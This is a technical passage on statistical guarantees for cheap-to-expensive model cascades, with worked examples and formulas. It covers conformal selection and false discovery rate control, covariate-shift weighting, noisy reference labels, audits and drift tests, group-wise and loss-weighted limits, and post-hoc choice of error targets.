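Labels from deferred inputs are also a biased sample. Suppose a calibration set contains 99 bad inputs, ten of which score above the current cutoff. A new input at the cutoff, ranked only against these bad inputs, has a p-value of 11/100, or 0.11. The operator then adds 300 bad inputs that were deferred because they scored below the cutoff. The p-value falls to 11/400, or 0.0275, although neither the model nor the inputs have changed. The cascade would then keep more inputs, and the bad outputs among them would never enter the calibration set. The same labels would also make the cheap model's overall error rate look too high, because deferred inputs are harder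 than average.

*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) corrects the bias by sometimes calling the expensive model on inputs that the cheap model would otherwise answer. If this happens 10% of the time, each error found counts as nine, to represent the errors that went unchecked.

The method tracks a number called wealth for each candidate threshold. Wealth starts at 1, rises slightly after each input without an observed error, and falls after an observed error. If a threshold is unsafe, its wealth has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. The operator can therefore check as often as they like, and can adopt a threshold with 90% confidence once its wealth and that of every stricter threshold have reached 10. With an 8% loss limit and a typical bet, wealth grows by 0.8% per input without an observed error, so it takes 289 such inputs in a row to reach 10.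 One error with a weight of nine cuts wealth by 89%.

Yu and colleagues tested the method on a stream of MMLU-Pro questions with a fast and a slow reasoning model. The method sent 47% of the questions to the slow model and stayed within the 8% limit. An online rule that didn't correct for the missing labels exceeded the limit, and a version based on Hoeffding's inequality sent nearly every question to the slow model. As in *PAC Reasoning*, the limit applies to the average loss over all inputs.

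### Choosing between batches, online testing and a fixed threshold

If answers can wait, an operator should collect inputs into large batches and use conformal selection. If deferred inputs wait in a queue, online BH lets the cheap model answer some inputs immediately and can still let it answer more of the queued ones later.

If users need immediate answers and new inputs resemble the calibration data, a threshold fixed before deployment is usually better. It applies the same cutoff to every input, so the order of arrival doesn't matter and no budget can run out. For independent inputs, a threshold with a 5% selective error rate also has an FDR of at most 5% at every fixed time, the same guarantee that online testing provides. Statisticians developed LORD and SAFFRON for streams of separate experiments, which usually lack a set of similar past cases with known answers. A cascade has such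 a set, and a fixed threshold uses it more fully.

Online FDR control makes more sense when no single threshold fits the stream, for example because it mixes many tasks whose scores aren't comparable. P-values or e-values put the tasks on a common scale, and e-values are safer if inputs share calibration data. The feedback methods of Lu and colleagues can be used only if someone promptly checks the kept outputs too. An operator who has labels only for deferred inputs should leave those inputs out of the calibration set.

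## When new inputs or reference labels differ from the calibration data

The FDR guarantee assumes that the calibration data and the new inputs are exchangeable. In a cascade, bad outputs must therefore be as common among the new inputs as in the calibration data, and must get similar scores. If either condition fails, the procedure still produces an estimated FDP at or below the target, because the estimate uses no labels from the new batch.

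### How exchangeability fails

New topics can break both conditions at once. A cheap model usually makes more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and it may make them with high confidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite-image models on increasingly degraded images. On clean images, dropping the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy. This gain fell to zero as the images got worse, and for the most overconfident models, dropping those predictions lowered accuracy.

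A new version of the cheap model makes the reference labels obsolete, because they were assigned to the old version's outputs. A change in sampling settings or numerical precision can do the same. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of test items and rerunning it after every such change. If the criterion is agreement with the expensive model, this takes little work, because the operator can reuse the expensive model's stored answers.

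Hand-picked calibration data often contain too many easy cases. Suppose the cheap model is always right on easy inputs and wrong on half of the hard ones. The calibration set has 600 easy inputs and 399 hard ones, but the new batch has 200 easy and 800 hard. The target is 10%, and screening has reached a cutoff with the following numbers of inputs above it.

| Inputs above the cutoff | Calibration data | New batch |
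|---|---|---|
| Easy, good output | 540 | 180 |
| Hard, good output | 70 | 140 |
| Hard, bad output | 39 | 80 |

The estimated FDP is (1 + 39)/400, or 10%, so screening stops and the cascade keeps 400 outputs. But 80 of them, or 20%, are bad. The only visible sign of this is that fewer inputs clear the cutoff than expected from the calibration data, which could also have a harmless cause.

Choi proves that, for these proportions, the FDR in large samples is at most twice the target $q$. If a share $p$ of calibration outputs and a share $r$ of new outputs are bad, and bad outputs have the same score distribution in both sets, the bound is $r \times \min(1, q/p)$. Here that is 0.4 × 0.1/0.2, or 20%. If $p$ is below the target, the procedure keeps almost all outputs and the FDR is $r$.

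The guarantee still holds when bad outputs are at least as common in the calibration data as in the new batch. An operator who can't be sure of this can rank new inputs only against bad calibration inputs and apply ordinary BH, without Conformal Labeling's adjustment for the error rate. This keeps the FDR at or below $qr$, here 4%, however common bad outputs are in the calibration data, but it lowers power.

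Neither safeguard works if bad outputs start to score higher, as they might when users learn which phrasings get past the deferral rule. In an example by Choi, 80% of the outputs in a batch of 2,000 are bad, and ordinary BH at a 10% target ranks the batch against 999 bad calibration outputs. BH must keep at least 20 outputs if it keeps any. If each bad output has a 1.5% chance of scoring above every calibration output, 24 will do so on average, and at least 20 will with probability 82%. In the worst case, no good output scores high enough to be kept, so everything BH keeps is bad and the FDR is at least 82%. A larger calibration set increases this risk because it lets BH keep smaller groups.

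### Weights for a shift in inputs

An operator can correct for one kind of change without new labels. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the chance of a bad output on any given input stays the same. Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, give each input $x$ a weight $w(x)$, which is proportional to how common such inputs are in the new batch relative to the calibration data. For a yes-or-no criterion, the weighted p-value of new input $j$ is

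$$p_j = \frac{w(x_j) + \sum_{\text{bad } i:\, s_i \ge s_j} w(x_i)}{w(x_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)}.$$

If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

In the example, easy inputs fell from 60% of the data to 20%, so each gets a weight of 1/3, and hard inputs rose from 40% to 80%, so each gets a weight of 2. For a hard input right at the cutoff, the p-value's numerator is 2 + 39 × 2 = 80 and its denominator is 1,000, so the p-value is 0.08 instead of 0.04. This is above the BH limit of 0.04 for the 400th input, so the cutoff no longer passes.

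Weighting the calibration examples can't correct for a change of model version, because a new version can have a different chance of a bad output on the same input. It also can't correct for a topic that never appears in the calibration data, since there are no examples of that topic to give more weight to.

Weighting also removes the positive dependence between p-values that share calibration data, which BH's usual proof relies on. With unequal weights, an input may have a small p-value because the calibration set happens to contain inputs with smaller weights, and this can make other p-values larger. Jin and Candès construct an example of this and find that it is likely when the calibration inputs that most often count against new ones also have the largest weights.

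Their solution, weighted conformalized selection, sets a separate cutoff for each new input $j$:

1. Add input $j$ to the calibration set as if its output were bad, and recompute the p-values of all the other new inputs against this larger set.
2. Set input $j$'s own p-value to zero and run BH on the batch. Let $R_j$ be the number of inputs BH keeps.
3. Let input $j$ through to the final step if its original weighted p-value is at most $qR_j/m$.
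4. Find the largest $r$ for which at least $r$ of the inputs that got through have $R_j \le r$, and keep those inputs.

To see why this controls the FDR, suppose the output of input $j$ is bad, so its provisional label is correct. The recomputed p-values depend on the pooled set of $n+1$ inputs but not on which one is new, so they give no information about input $j$'s rank in the pool. Therefore, given the pool and $R_j$, the chance that input $j$'s p-value is at most $qR_j/m$ is itself at most $qR_j/m$. The last step ensures that the final set has at least $R_j$ members, so a bad output adds at most $1/R_j$ to the FDP. Its expected contribution is then at most $q/m$, and summing over the $m$ inputs gives an FDR of at most $q$.

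This last step often keeps too few inputs. Jin and Candès also give randomized versions, which multiply each $R_j$ by a random number between 0 and 1 before the comparison. These versions always keep at least as many inputs as the original step.

### How far BH can exceed its target with weighted p-values

Jin and Candès found that plain BH with weighted p-values kept the FDR within its target in all their experiments, and they proved that it does so in the limit of large calibration sets. They left open whether this holds with finite data. Lim (2026) proves in *Almost Controlled* that the FDR can exceed the target. In one counterexample, with 80 calibration inputs, a batch of eight and a 10% target, the FDR is 11.36%.

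That case is extreme because the largest weight is 137 times the smallest. Lim's construction combines a few very heavy calibration inputs with a group of good new inputs that share a p-value close to a BH limit. When the calibration set contains few of the heavy inputs, the p-values of bad outputs fall. The shortage also moves the group across the limit, so BH's cutoff changes at the same time as those p-values fall.

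Lim proves that the relative excess, $\mathrm{FDR}/q - 1$, is at most about $1.6\sqrt{x}$ when $x = Bm/(nq)$ is small, where $B$ is the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. This bound is useful only with a lot of calibration data. With a target of $q = 10\%$ and a batch of $m = 100$, it guarantees an FDR of at most 13% once $n$ is about 38,000 times $B$, which is 190,000 calibration inputs for a weight ratio of 5. A batch of 1,000 needs ten times as many.

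The real excess is probably much smaller. In all the bad cases Lim found by computer search, the relative excess was at most $0.17\sqrt{x}$ as long as $B$ was no more than a tenth of $n$. By this unproven rule of thumb, about 14,500 calibration inputs would keep the FDR at or below 11% for the same batch of 100 and weight ratio of 5. Even with more extreme weights, the FDR did not exceed 1.52 times the target in any case found. An operator who needs a guarantee with less data can use weighted conformalized selection, which adds only the computation of one BH run per new input.

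### Estimated weights

All these results assume that the operator knows the weights, but usually the operator has to estimate them. This requires only unlabeled inputs. One common method is to train a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones and convert its probabilities into weights.

Jin and Candès show that if every estimated weight is within a factor of $\gamma$ of the true one, the FDR of weighted conformalized selection is at most about $\gamma^2 q$ in a large batch. For a target of $q = 10\%$, the bound is 14.4% if the weights are within a factor of 1.2 and 22.5% if they are within a factor of 1.5. The bound depends on the worst error for any input, so one rare topic with a badly estimated weight can make it too loose to be useful. It also requires the operator to estimate the weights from data separate from the calibration set and the batch.

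The experimental evidence is more encouraging but limited. *Denoised Conformal Alignment for Reliable Selection of Conditional Average Treatment Effect Predictions* (2026) estimated weights from unlabeled inputs, and the realized FDR stayed stable in a test with one representative shift. With weights adjusted to fit a model of the risk on each input, the procedure in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) controls the error in large samples if either the original weights or the risk model is accurate.

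### Faulty reference labels

The calibration inputs may be representative and still have wrong labels. If reviewers miss half of the bad outputs, regardless of score, the procedure counts half as many bad calibration inputs as it should, and a 5% target allows a true FDR of about 10%. If reviewers instead mark good outputs as bad, the procedure defers more inputs than it needs to.

Yu, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, study both effects. Their main noise model is a table of probabilities that a true label $j$ appears in the data as label $k$. It assumes these probabilities depend only on the true label, not on the input. The simplest case, called randomized response, replaces a share $\epsilon$ of the labels with random draws from the $K$ possible labels.

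Random noise of this kind mostly costs power, because a correct answer rarely matches a random label. If the true FDP among some outputs is $F$, the share that appears to be wrong is

$$(1-\epsilon)F + \epsilon\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right).$$

With ten labels and 10% noise, even perfect outputs appear wrong 9% of the time, so a procedure with a 5% target would keep almost no outputs. The correction in this case raises the limit on the apparent error rate to 13.5%, which corresponds to a true error rate of 5%.

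For other kinds of noise, Yu and colleagues weight each calibration input whose output is labeled wrong by the probability that the output is actually wrong, divided by the probability that the label would mark it wrong. They calculate both from a classifier's probabilities and the noise table. They then use the loosest cutoff that keeps the corrected FDP estimate within the target. This controls the FDR only in the limit of large samples, and only if the weights are accurate.

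They compared the corrected method with PSP, an uncorrected procedure that uses the same formula as Conformal Labeling. One test used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs labeled by crowd workers, with a 5% FDR target and between 500 and 9,500 calibration images. Both methods met the target, and the corrected one had more power at every calibration size. In a second test, they randomly flipped income labels from California census data, as a privacy system might. The corrected method's FDR was close to each target from 5% to 20%, and it had substantially more power than ordinary conformal selection.

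The operator has to estimate the noise rate, typically from a small sample with carefully checked labels. Overestimating it is dangerous because that loosens the limit too much. In simulations with 10% random noise, assuming a rate between 5% and 10% kept the FDR within the target, with some loss of power at the low end. Assuming the wrong pattern of noise also did little harm in a simulation. But human reviewers probably make more mistakes on hard inputs, and the noise table doesn't account for this.

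### When the expensive model is the reference

If the criterion is agreement with the expensive model, the share of wrong answers can still be bounded. When the cheap model is wrong, either its answer differs from the expensive model's or both models are wrong. So the share of wrong answers among the kept inputs is at most the share on which the models disagree plus the share on which the expensive model is wrong. If the models disagree on 5% of the kept inputs and the expensive model is wrong on 4% of them, at most 9% of the kept answers are wrong.

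This bound holds whether or not the two models' errors are related. The share reaches 9% if the cheap model is wrong in every disagreement and also repeats all of the expensive model's mistakes. It could be as low as 1% if the cheap model is right wherever the expensive one is wrong.

The 4% must be the expensive model's error rate on the kept inputs. Suppose the operator knows only that the expensive model is wrong on 4% of all inputs, and the cascade keeps 40% of them. All of those errors could be among the kept inputs, which would make the expensive model wrong on 10% of them and raise the bound to 15%. Human checks can tighten the bound by estimating how often both models give the same wrong answer. People need to check only a random sample of the kept inputs on which the models agree. If both models give the same wrong answer on 1% of the kept inputs, the cheap model is wrong on at most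 6% of them.

### Auditing kept inputs

A cascade normally gets no labels for the inputs its cheap model answers, so the most direct way to detect a problem is to send a random sample of those inputs to the expensive model too. This reveals a rise in disagreement between the models from any cause, including new topics, a changed model or users who have adapted. It can't reveal mistakes that both models make.

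Suppose the cheap model in a cascade answers 1,000 inputs a day and the operator audits 2% of those answers, giving 200 audited answers after ten days. If the disagreement rate is 5%, the chance that 16 or more of them disagree with the reference labels is about 5%. If the rate has risen to 10%, the chance is about 86%. An alarm at 16 disagreements would usually catch such a doubling within ten days. Catching a rise from 5% to 7% equally reliably takes about 1,000 audited answers, or 50 days. A problem confined to a small topic, which gets few audits, can therefore go unnoticed for a long time unless the operator audits that topic more heavily.

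These figures are for a single test at a fixed time. Repeating it every day would produce many more false alarms, so continuous monitoring needs a sequential test, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) covers audits of product changes released without a live experiment and shows that random audits support valid conclusions at any audit rate. A higher rate mainly makes detection faster.

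If human verdicts are the standard, the expensive model's labels can supplement a small number of them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error rate from a stronger model's labels, then corrects the estimate by comparing those labels with human ones on a few inputs. The method raises an alarm when a lower confidence bound on the average error since deployment exceeds the initial error rate by more than a set tolerance.

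The test used a small language model, with one human label and 15 unlabeled questions per step. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 as the stronger model, it came at about step 450. Part of the delay comes from averaging the error over the whole period since deployment, because the good early results dilute the later errors.

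### Tests that need no labels

A sequential test of the scores can react much sooner. In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) rank each new score against a fixed set of reference scores and bet that the ranks will drift up or down. The test's wealth measures the evidence for a shift, as in *Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning*. If nothing has changed, wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 unless the reference set is unusually unrepresentative, so the test raises an alarm at 20.

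Earlier tests of this kind gradually lost wealth before a shift and had to regain it afterward, so they took longer to detect shifts that came later. Liu and colleagues divide the initial wealth among many bettors, one starting at each step, so some of it is still intact when the shift arrives. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and they prove that no test with the same protection against false alarms can do fundamentally better. With 1,000 reference images and 8,000 clean images before a severe corruption, the median delay was 51 images, compared with 245 for the earlier method. At 1,000 images a day, 51 images arrive in a little over an hour.

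The test would probably also catch the shift from easy to hard inputs in the earlier example, since the share of inputs above the cutoff falls from about 65% to 40%. But it detects changes in scores rather than errors, so an alarm may mean only that users are asking easier questions. And if the cheap model makes confident mistakes on a new topic, the scores may hardly change. *Beyond Accuracy* concluded that the models' own confidence could not reveal the shifts it tested. The reference set also limits sensitivity. With 1,000 reference scores and a standard 95% confidence band, the detection guarantee covers only shifts that move the average rank by more than about 4 percentage points.

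Score tests are therefore best used as a fast warning, with audits to establish whether the error rate has risen. Rerunning the fixed set of test items checks whether one of the models has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) addresses the case where the model that judges the outputs changes over time, which can look like a decline in the system it judges. If the expensive model starts answering the same stored items differently, the problem may be in the reference rather than the cheap model.

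After a confirmed alarm, the operator needs new calibration data. The audited inputs alone are not enough, because they include only inputs that the cascade kept. Choi recommends labeling a random sample of the new population, which restores the guarantee regardless of what happened to the old data. A sample of 100 is enough to restart with a 10% target, but the procedure must then keep at least 100 inputs in a batch of 1,000 if it keeps any. If 80 of the 100 sampled outputs are bad and the operator adds 199 inputs with bad outputs from the old calibration set, that minimum falls to 29, but this is safe only if bad outputs still score as they did before. Choi also derives a correction for cases where those scores have changed, but the corrected procedure never keeps an input that the new sample alone would have deferred.

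## What an average guarantee leaves unprotected

If the calibration data match the new inputs and every reference label is right, a cascade with a 10% target has an FDR of at most 10%. The FDR is an average over calibration sets and batches, so this doesn't guarantee that at most 10% of the cheap model's accepted answers are wrong in a particular batch or for each group of users. It also doesn't limit the harm that the errors do. Other methods can provide some of these guarantees, but they have less power or need more data.

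### One batch can exceed the target

An FDR limit alone guarantees little about any one batch. If half of all batches have no bad outputs among those kept and the other half have 20%, the FDR is 10%. With the same FDR, the FDP could reach 50% in as many as one batch in five.

Conformal p-values allow a more precise statement than an average guarantee. They come from a ranked list that puts the bad calibration inputs first, and a new input is equally likely to land anywhere in that list. So the number of new inputs that land near the top has a known distribution, and they include every new input with a bad output and a small p-value.

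For example, with 999 calibration inputs and a p-value cutoff fixed in advance at 0.04, at most 40 bad outputs pass on average in a batch of 1,000, and with 95% probability no more than about 55 do. If the cascade keeps 400 outputs, the estimated FDP is 10% and the 95% bound is about 14%. If it keeps 40 outputs from a batch of 100, the estimate is also 10%, but the 95% bound is eight bad outputs, or 20%.

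BH chooses its cutoff from the data, so a bound for one fixed cutoff doesn't apply to it. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, construct a bound that holds at every cutoff at once. Their method simulates the ranks:

1. Draw $n+m$ random numbers, treat them as the scores of $n$ calibration inputs and $m$ new ones, and compute the $m$ p-values.
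2. Find the cutoff $t$ at which the share of p-values at or below $t$ most exceeds $t$, relative to the normal spread at that cutoff. Record the size of this excess.
3. Repeat many times and find the excess that 90% of the simulated batches stay within. This gives a curve $G(t)$.
4. For the real batch, the bound on the FDP at cutoff $t$ is $mG(t)$ divided by the number of inputs kept.

With 90% probability, the true FDP is below this bound at every cutoff, so the operator can choose a cutoff after seeing the whole curve. Measuring the excess relative to its normal spread makes the bound tighter at small cutoffs, where a cascade usually operates. A second step can tighten it further by using the bound at one cutoff to limit the errors at another. If at most 3 of the 50 highest-ranked outputs are bad, then at most 13 of the top 60 are, because ten more outputs can add at most ten errors.

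Song and colleagues tested the method on 30,060 drug-target pairs. The 90% bound held at every cutoff in 92 of 100 runs. Because the bound has to cover all cutoffs, it is loose at any single one, including the cutoff that BH picks. An operator who insists on a 10% bound rather than a 10% estimate will therefore keep fewer outputs. The method also requires exchangeable data. Its bound applies to the current batch, unlike the confidence guarantee for a fixed threshold, which applies to the long-run error rate.

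### Batches that keep nothing

A batch with no kept outputs adds zero to the FDR. If a rule keeps nothing in 90% of batches and only bad outputs in the rest, its FDR is 10%, yet every answer that users receive from the cheap model is bad.

The positive false discovery rate, or pFDR, leaves out the empty batches:

$$\mathrm{pFDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{R}\,\middle|\,R>0\right] = \frac{\mathrm{FDR}}{P(R>0)}.$$

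In the example, the positive FDR (pFDR) is 0.1/0.1, or 100%. According to *Error-rate and decision-theoretic methods of multiple testing*, John Storey recommended this measure because the factor $P(R>0)$ makes the ordinary FDR harder to interpret. *False discovery and false nondiscovery rates in single-step multiple testing procedures* restates Storey's result that, for a fixed cutoff and independent, identically distributed tests, the pFDR is the probability that a null hypothesis is true given that the test rejected it. In a cascade, this probability is the selective error rate.

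An operator can estimate how far the pFDR exceeds the FDR by recording how often the cascade keeps anything. If it does so in 80% of batches and the FDR is at most 10%, the pFDR is at most 12.5%. The two rates differ most when batches are small, the target is strict or the score is weak.

Benjamini and Hochberg did not use pFDR because no procedure can guarantee a low pFDR in every case. Chi (2007), in *Sample size and positive false discovery rate control for multiple testing*, shows that control depends on how well the data separate true null hypotheses from false ones. Suppose half of the cheap model's outputs are bad, and a good output is never more than five times as likely as a bad one to clear a cutoff. Then at least one in six of the outputs above any cutoff is bad, so no cutoff can achieve a pFDR of 10%. More calibration data would not help, so the operator needs a better model or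 more evidence about each input, such as extra samples from the cheap model.

Huang and colleagues set the satisfaction rate of their edge-cloud cascade to zero in any batch where it keeps nothing, so the average rate is $P(R>0) - \mathrm{FDR}$ rather than $1-\mathrm{FDR}$. A cascade that keeps nothing in 30% of batches and makes no errors in the others has an FDR of zero but an average satisfaction rate of 70%.

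### Easy inputs can hide errors on hard ones

Suppose a cascade keeps 1,000 outputs: 900 for easy inputs, with no errors, and 100 for hard inputs, with 50 errors. The FDP is 5%, but half the outputs kept for hard inputs are wrong. This can happen even when the procedure works as intended, because a low error rate on easy inputs lets it keep riskier outputs without exceeding the overall limit.

Rava, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved*, found this problem in data on criminal defendants from Broward County, Florida. The data came from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. The researchers trained their own model to pick out likely reoffenders, aiming for at most 25% false selections. The overall share of false selections was close to that target, but the shares for different racial groups were far from it, even though the same model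 and cutoff applied to everyone.

Their method requires the limit on false selections to hold in each group. It replaces each person's score with an "R-value", which is roughly the lowest error target at which the procedure would select that person, calculated using only their own group. Selecting everyone with an R-value of at most 25% brought the share of false selections to about 25% in every group. People the procedure doesn't select get a separate review, much like deferred inputs in a cascade.

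Jin and Candès describe the simplest version for conformal selection, which is to run the procedure separately in each group. This divides the calibration data among the groups. With 500 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 and a 5% target, a single run on the whole batch must keep at least 40 of the 1,000 inputs if it keeps any. If the inputs are split into ten equal groups, each group has 50 calibration inputs and 100 new ones, and each run must keep at least 40 of its 100 new inputs if it keeps any. A group in which the cheap model can handle only a fifth of the inputs will usually keep none.

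Limiting the FDR in each group also doesn't guarantee the same limit overall. Suppose two independent groups contain only bad outputs, and for each group the procedure keeps at least one output in 10% of batches. The FDR is 10% in each group, but the procedure keeps bad outputs from at least one group in 19% of batches, so the overall FDR is 19%. The overall FDR can't exceed the sum of the group FDRs, so 5% targets in two groups guarantee an overall FDR of at most 10%. When the procedure keeps many outputs from every group, the overall rate is close to a weighted average of the group rates, and lowering the group targets matters little.

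### Why no method can certify every input

An operator has to name the groups in advance, and errors can still concentrate within a group. Shrinking the groups eventually leaves one input in each, and no useful guarantee is possible for a single input without assumptions about the data.

The cheap model could always be wrong on a group of unusual inputs that makes up 0.01% of the workload. A calibration set of 1,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing none of them, in which case the data would look the same if the model were always right on that group. A rule that guaranteed a low error rate on every input would have to allow for any input belonging to such a group, so it would defer almost everything.

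Prediction sets have the same limitation, and switching to p-values doesn't avoid it. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) shows that, for weighted conformal methods, a p-value's error at a given input equals the coverage error of the matching prediction set.

A compromise is to give nearby calibration inputs more weight. *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) computes a p-value using the same kind of weights as the localized sets in the edge-cloud cascade. This localized p-value is exactly valid on average over all inputs and approximately valid within any fixed region, with the approximation improving as the neighborhood shrinks.

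But a smaller neighborhood contains less data. If 10,000 calibration inputs are spread evenly over three features, a window that covers a tenth of each feature's range contains about ten of them. With five features, it contains an average of 0.1. An operator can therefore localize on a few important features, such as topic and length, but not on every feature of an input. The weights also disturb the dependence that BH relies on, so Wu and colleagues add a correction step to control the FDR.

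The procedure was designed to find outliers among cases with known outcomes, so a cascade would need an adapted version. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) proposes a newer localized p-value with finite-sample validity, also designed to detect outliers.

*Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) offers a different compromise, which is to build a prediction set for each selected input. The set contains the true answer with, say, 90% probability given that the input was selected. To build it, the method finds the calibration inputs that the procedure would also have selected in the new input's place. These remain comparable with the new input after selection, so the usual rank argument applies to them. The method works with conformal selection and avoids the problem of empty batches, because the probability is conditional on the input having been selected.

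In a cascade, the user would receive a set of possible answers instead of one. If the procedure would have selected fewer than nine of the calibration inputs, a 90% set has to include every possible answer. The guarantee also averages over all the kept inputs, so a hard group among them can still have lower coverage.

### Minor and serious errors

The FDR counts a misspelled name in a medical report the same as a missed fracture. Suppose an operator assigns a loss of 0.05 to a misspelled name and 1 to a missed fracture. If a cascade keeps 100 reports and ten have errors, the FDP is 10% either way, but the average loss per report is 0.005 if all ten errors are misspelled names and 0.1 if all ten are missed fractures.

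In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin limit this average directly. Their method, SCoRE, accepts any loss $L$ between 0 and 1 and controls the expected average loss among the kept outputs. If every loss is 0 or 1, this expected average is the FDR.

SCoRE replaces the count of bad calibration inputs with the sum of their losses. If $R$ new inputs and a set $A$ of calibration inputs score above a cutoff, its estimate of the average loss is essentially

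$$\frac{m}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1+\sum_{i \in A} L_i}{R}.$$

The added 1 allows for the largest possible loss on a new input. SCoRE uses this kind of estimate to give each new input an e-value $E_j$ such that $L_jE_j$ averages at most one. It then keeps the largest number $k$ of inputs whose e-values are all at least $m/(\alpha k)$, where $\alpha$ is the limit on the average loss. Each kept input adds $L_j/k$ to the average loss, and $L_j/k$ is at most $\alpha L_jE_j/m$. This bound has an expected value of at most $\alpha/m$, so summing over the $m$ inputs gives the limit $\alpha$.

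The best score also changes. If all kept outputs are equally valuable, it should rank inputs by expected loss instead of the chance of an error. An input with a 20% chance of a misspelling has an expected loss of 0.01, and one with a 5% chance of a missed fracture has an expected loss of 0.05. A score designed for the FDR would rank the second input ahead of the first, although the second's expected loss is five times as large. Bai and Jin show that when some outputs are worth more than others, the best ranking in large samples subtracts $\alpha$ from the expected loss and divides the result by the output's value.

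SCoRE needs more calibration data when ordinary losses are small compared with the worst one, because the limit on the loss must then be small too. With 500 calibration inputs and a batch of 1,000, SCoRE must keep either no outputs or at least 40 at a limit of 0.05, and either none or at least 200 at a limit of 0.01. The method can also lose some power because it accounts for every possible loss on the new input. When losses are 0 or 1, it never keeps more outputs than ordinary conformal selection, but the two methods are equal if SCoRE considers only a loss of 1. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that the e-value approach does not guarantee any minimum usefulness with finite data.

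The limit is still an average, so one missed fracture counts the same as 20 misspellings. If no number of small improvements could make up for one serious error, the operator should set a separate limit on serious errors.

### Choosing the target after seeing the results

The FDR guarantee requires the operator to fix the target in advance, but the right target may depend on the batch. If a 5% target selects almost no cases, the operator may want to try 10%. Song and colleagues simulated an analyst who starts at 5% and raises the target in steps of 5 percentage points until the procedure selects at least 5% of the cases. The true FDP exceeded the final target but stayed below their simultaneous bound.

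Zhu and Simeone (2026), in *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates*, propose post-hoc conformal selection, which gives the operator a list of sets of outputs to potentially keep, each with an estimated FDP. The operator may choose among them using any preference about size and error, for example by taking the set with the lowest estimate among those with at least 50 outputs.

The method needs an e-value that doesn't depend on a target. It uses the size of the scores, not only their ranks. In a cascade, the score $S$ could be the predicted odds that an output is acceptable. The acceptable calibration inputs count as almost zero, so the e-value of new input $j$ is approximately

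$$E_j = \frac{(n+1)S_j}{S_j + \sum_{\text{bad } i} S_i}.$$

The estimated FDP for keeping the top $k$ inputs is $m/(kE_{(k)})$, where $E_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value. The table shows the first six inputs of a batch of ten. There are 99 calibration inputs, and the scores of their bad outputs add up to 20.

| Inputs kept | Score of the last one | Its e-value | Estimated FDP |
|---|---|---|---|
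| 1 | 80 | 80 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 60 | 75 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 20 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 10.0% |
| 6 | 2 | 9.1 | 18.3% |

An operator who wants the lowest estimate would keep four inputs, and one who needs at least five would keep five and report 10%.

Write $\hat\alpha$ for the estimate that goes with the chosen set. The exact guarantee is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathrm{FDP}}{\hat\alpha}\right] \le 1.$$

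The guarantee holds because every kept input has an e-value of at least $m/(k\hat\alpha)$. Each bad output adds $1/k$ to the FDP, so it adds at most $E_j/m$ to the ratio $\mathrm{FDP}/\hat\alpha$. That bound doesn't contain $k$ or $\hat\alpha$, so it applies however the operator chooses $\hat\alpha$. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) credits Wang and Ramdas with the first proof that e-values allow this kind of choice.

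The guarantee implies that the FDP is at least five times the reported estimate in at most a fifth of batches, but not that the FDR is at most the average estimate. Suppose the estimate is 5% in half of all batches, which have no errors, and 40% in the other half, which have an FDP of 80%. The ratios of FDP to estimate are 0 and 2, which average 1, so the guarantee holds. Yet the FDR is 40% and the average estimate is 22.5%. Zhu and Simeone describe the average estimate as an approximate upper bound on the FDR. Their approximation ignores any tendency of the FDP to rise and fall with the estimate, so it is reliable only when the estimate varies little between batches. If the estimate never varies, the guarantee is ordinary FDR control.

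Zhu and Simeone also cap the estimate at 100%, which can break the guarantee. Suppose there is one calibration input and one new input, both bad, with scores of 1 and 3 in random order. The new input's e-value is 0.5 or 1.5, so its uncapped estimate is 200% or 67%. If the operator always keeps the new input, the ratio of the true share of bad inputs to the capped estimate is 1 or 1.5. The average is 1.25, above the guaranteed limit of 1. Ruling out any set with an uncapped estimate above 100% avoids this.

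The e-values are also sensitive to confident mistakes. Replacing one acceptable calibration output in the example with a bad one that scores 1,000 would raise the lowest estimate for any set from 5% to 90%. In a conformal p-value, that output would count only once, however high its score. An operator can limit this effect by capping the scores or choosing a less extreme scale, as long as the choice doesn't use the calibration data.

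In Zhu and Simeone's main comparison, the method met a minimum-size requirement in every run, and its average ratio of FDP to estimate was closest to one. Choosing a BH target after seeing the data gave an average ratio above one. Two alternatives kept the average below one but were conservative. One chose the target on half of the calibration data, and the other used a simultaneous bound of the kind Song and colleagues developed. On a set of molecules, post-hoc selection that required at least a tenth of the batch to be selected had a higher FDP than ordinary conformal selection.

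*Discovery-Targeted False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) picks the error level to get close to a target number of discoveries, and its FDR guarantee accounts for this choice. Its theory assumes independent p-values, so it doesn't directly cover a cascade whose inputs share calibration data.
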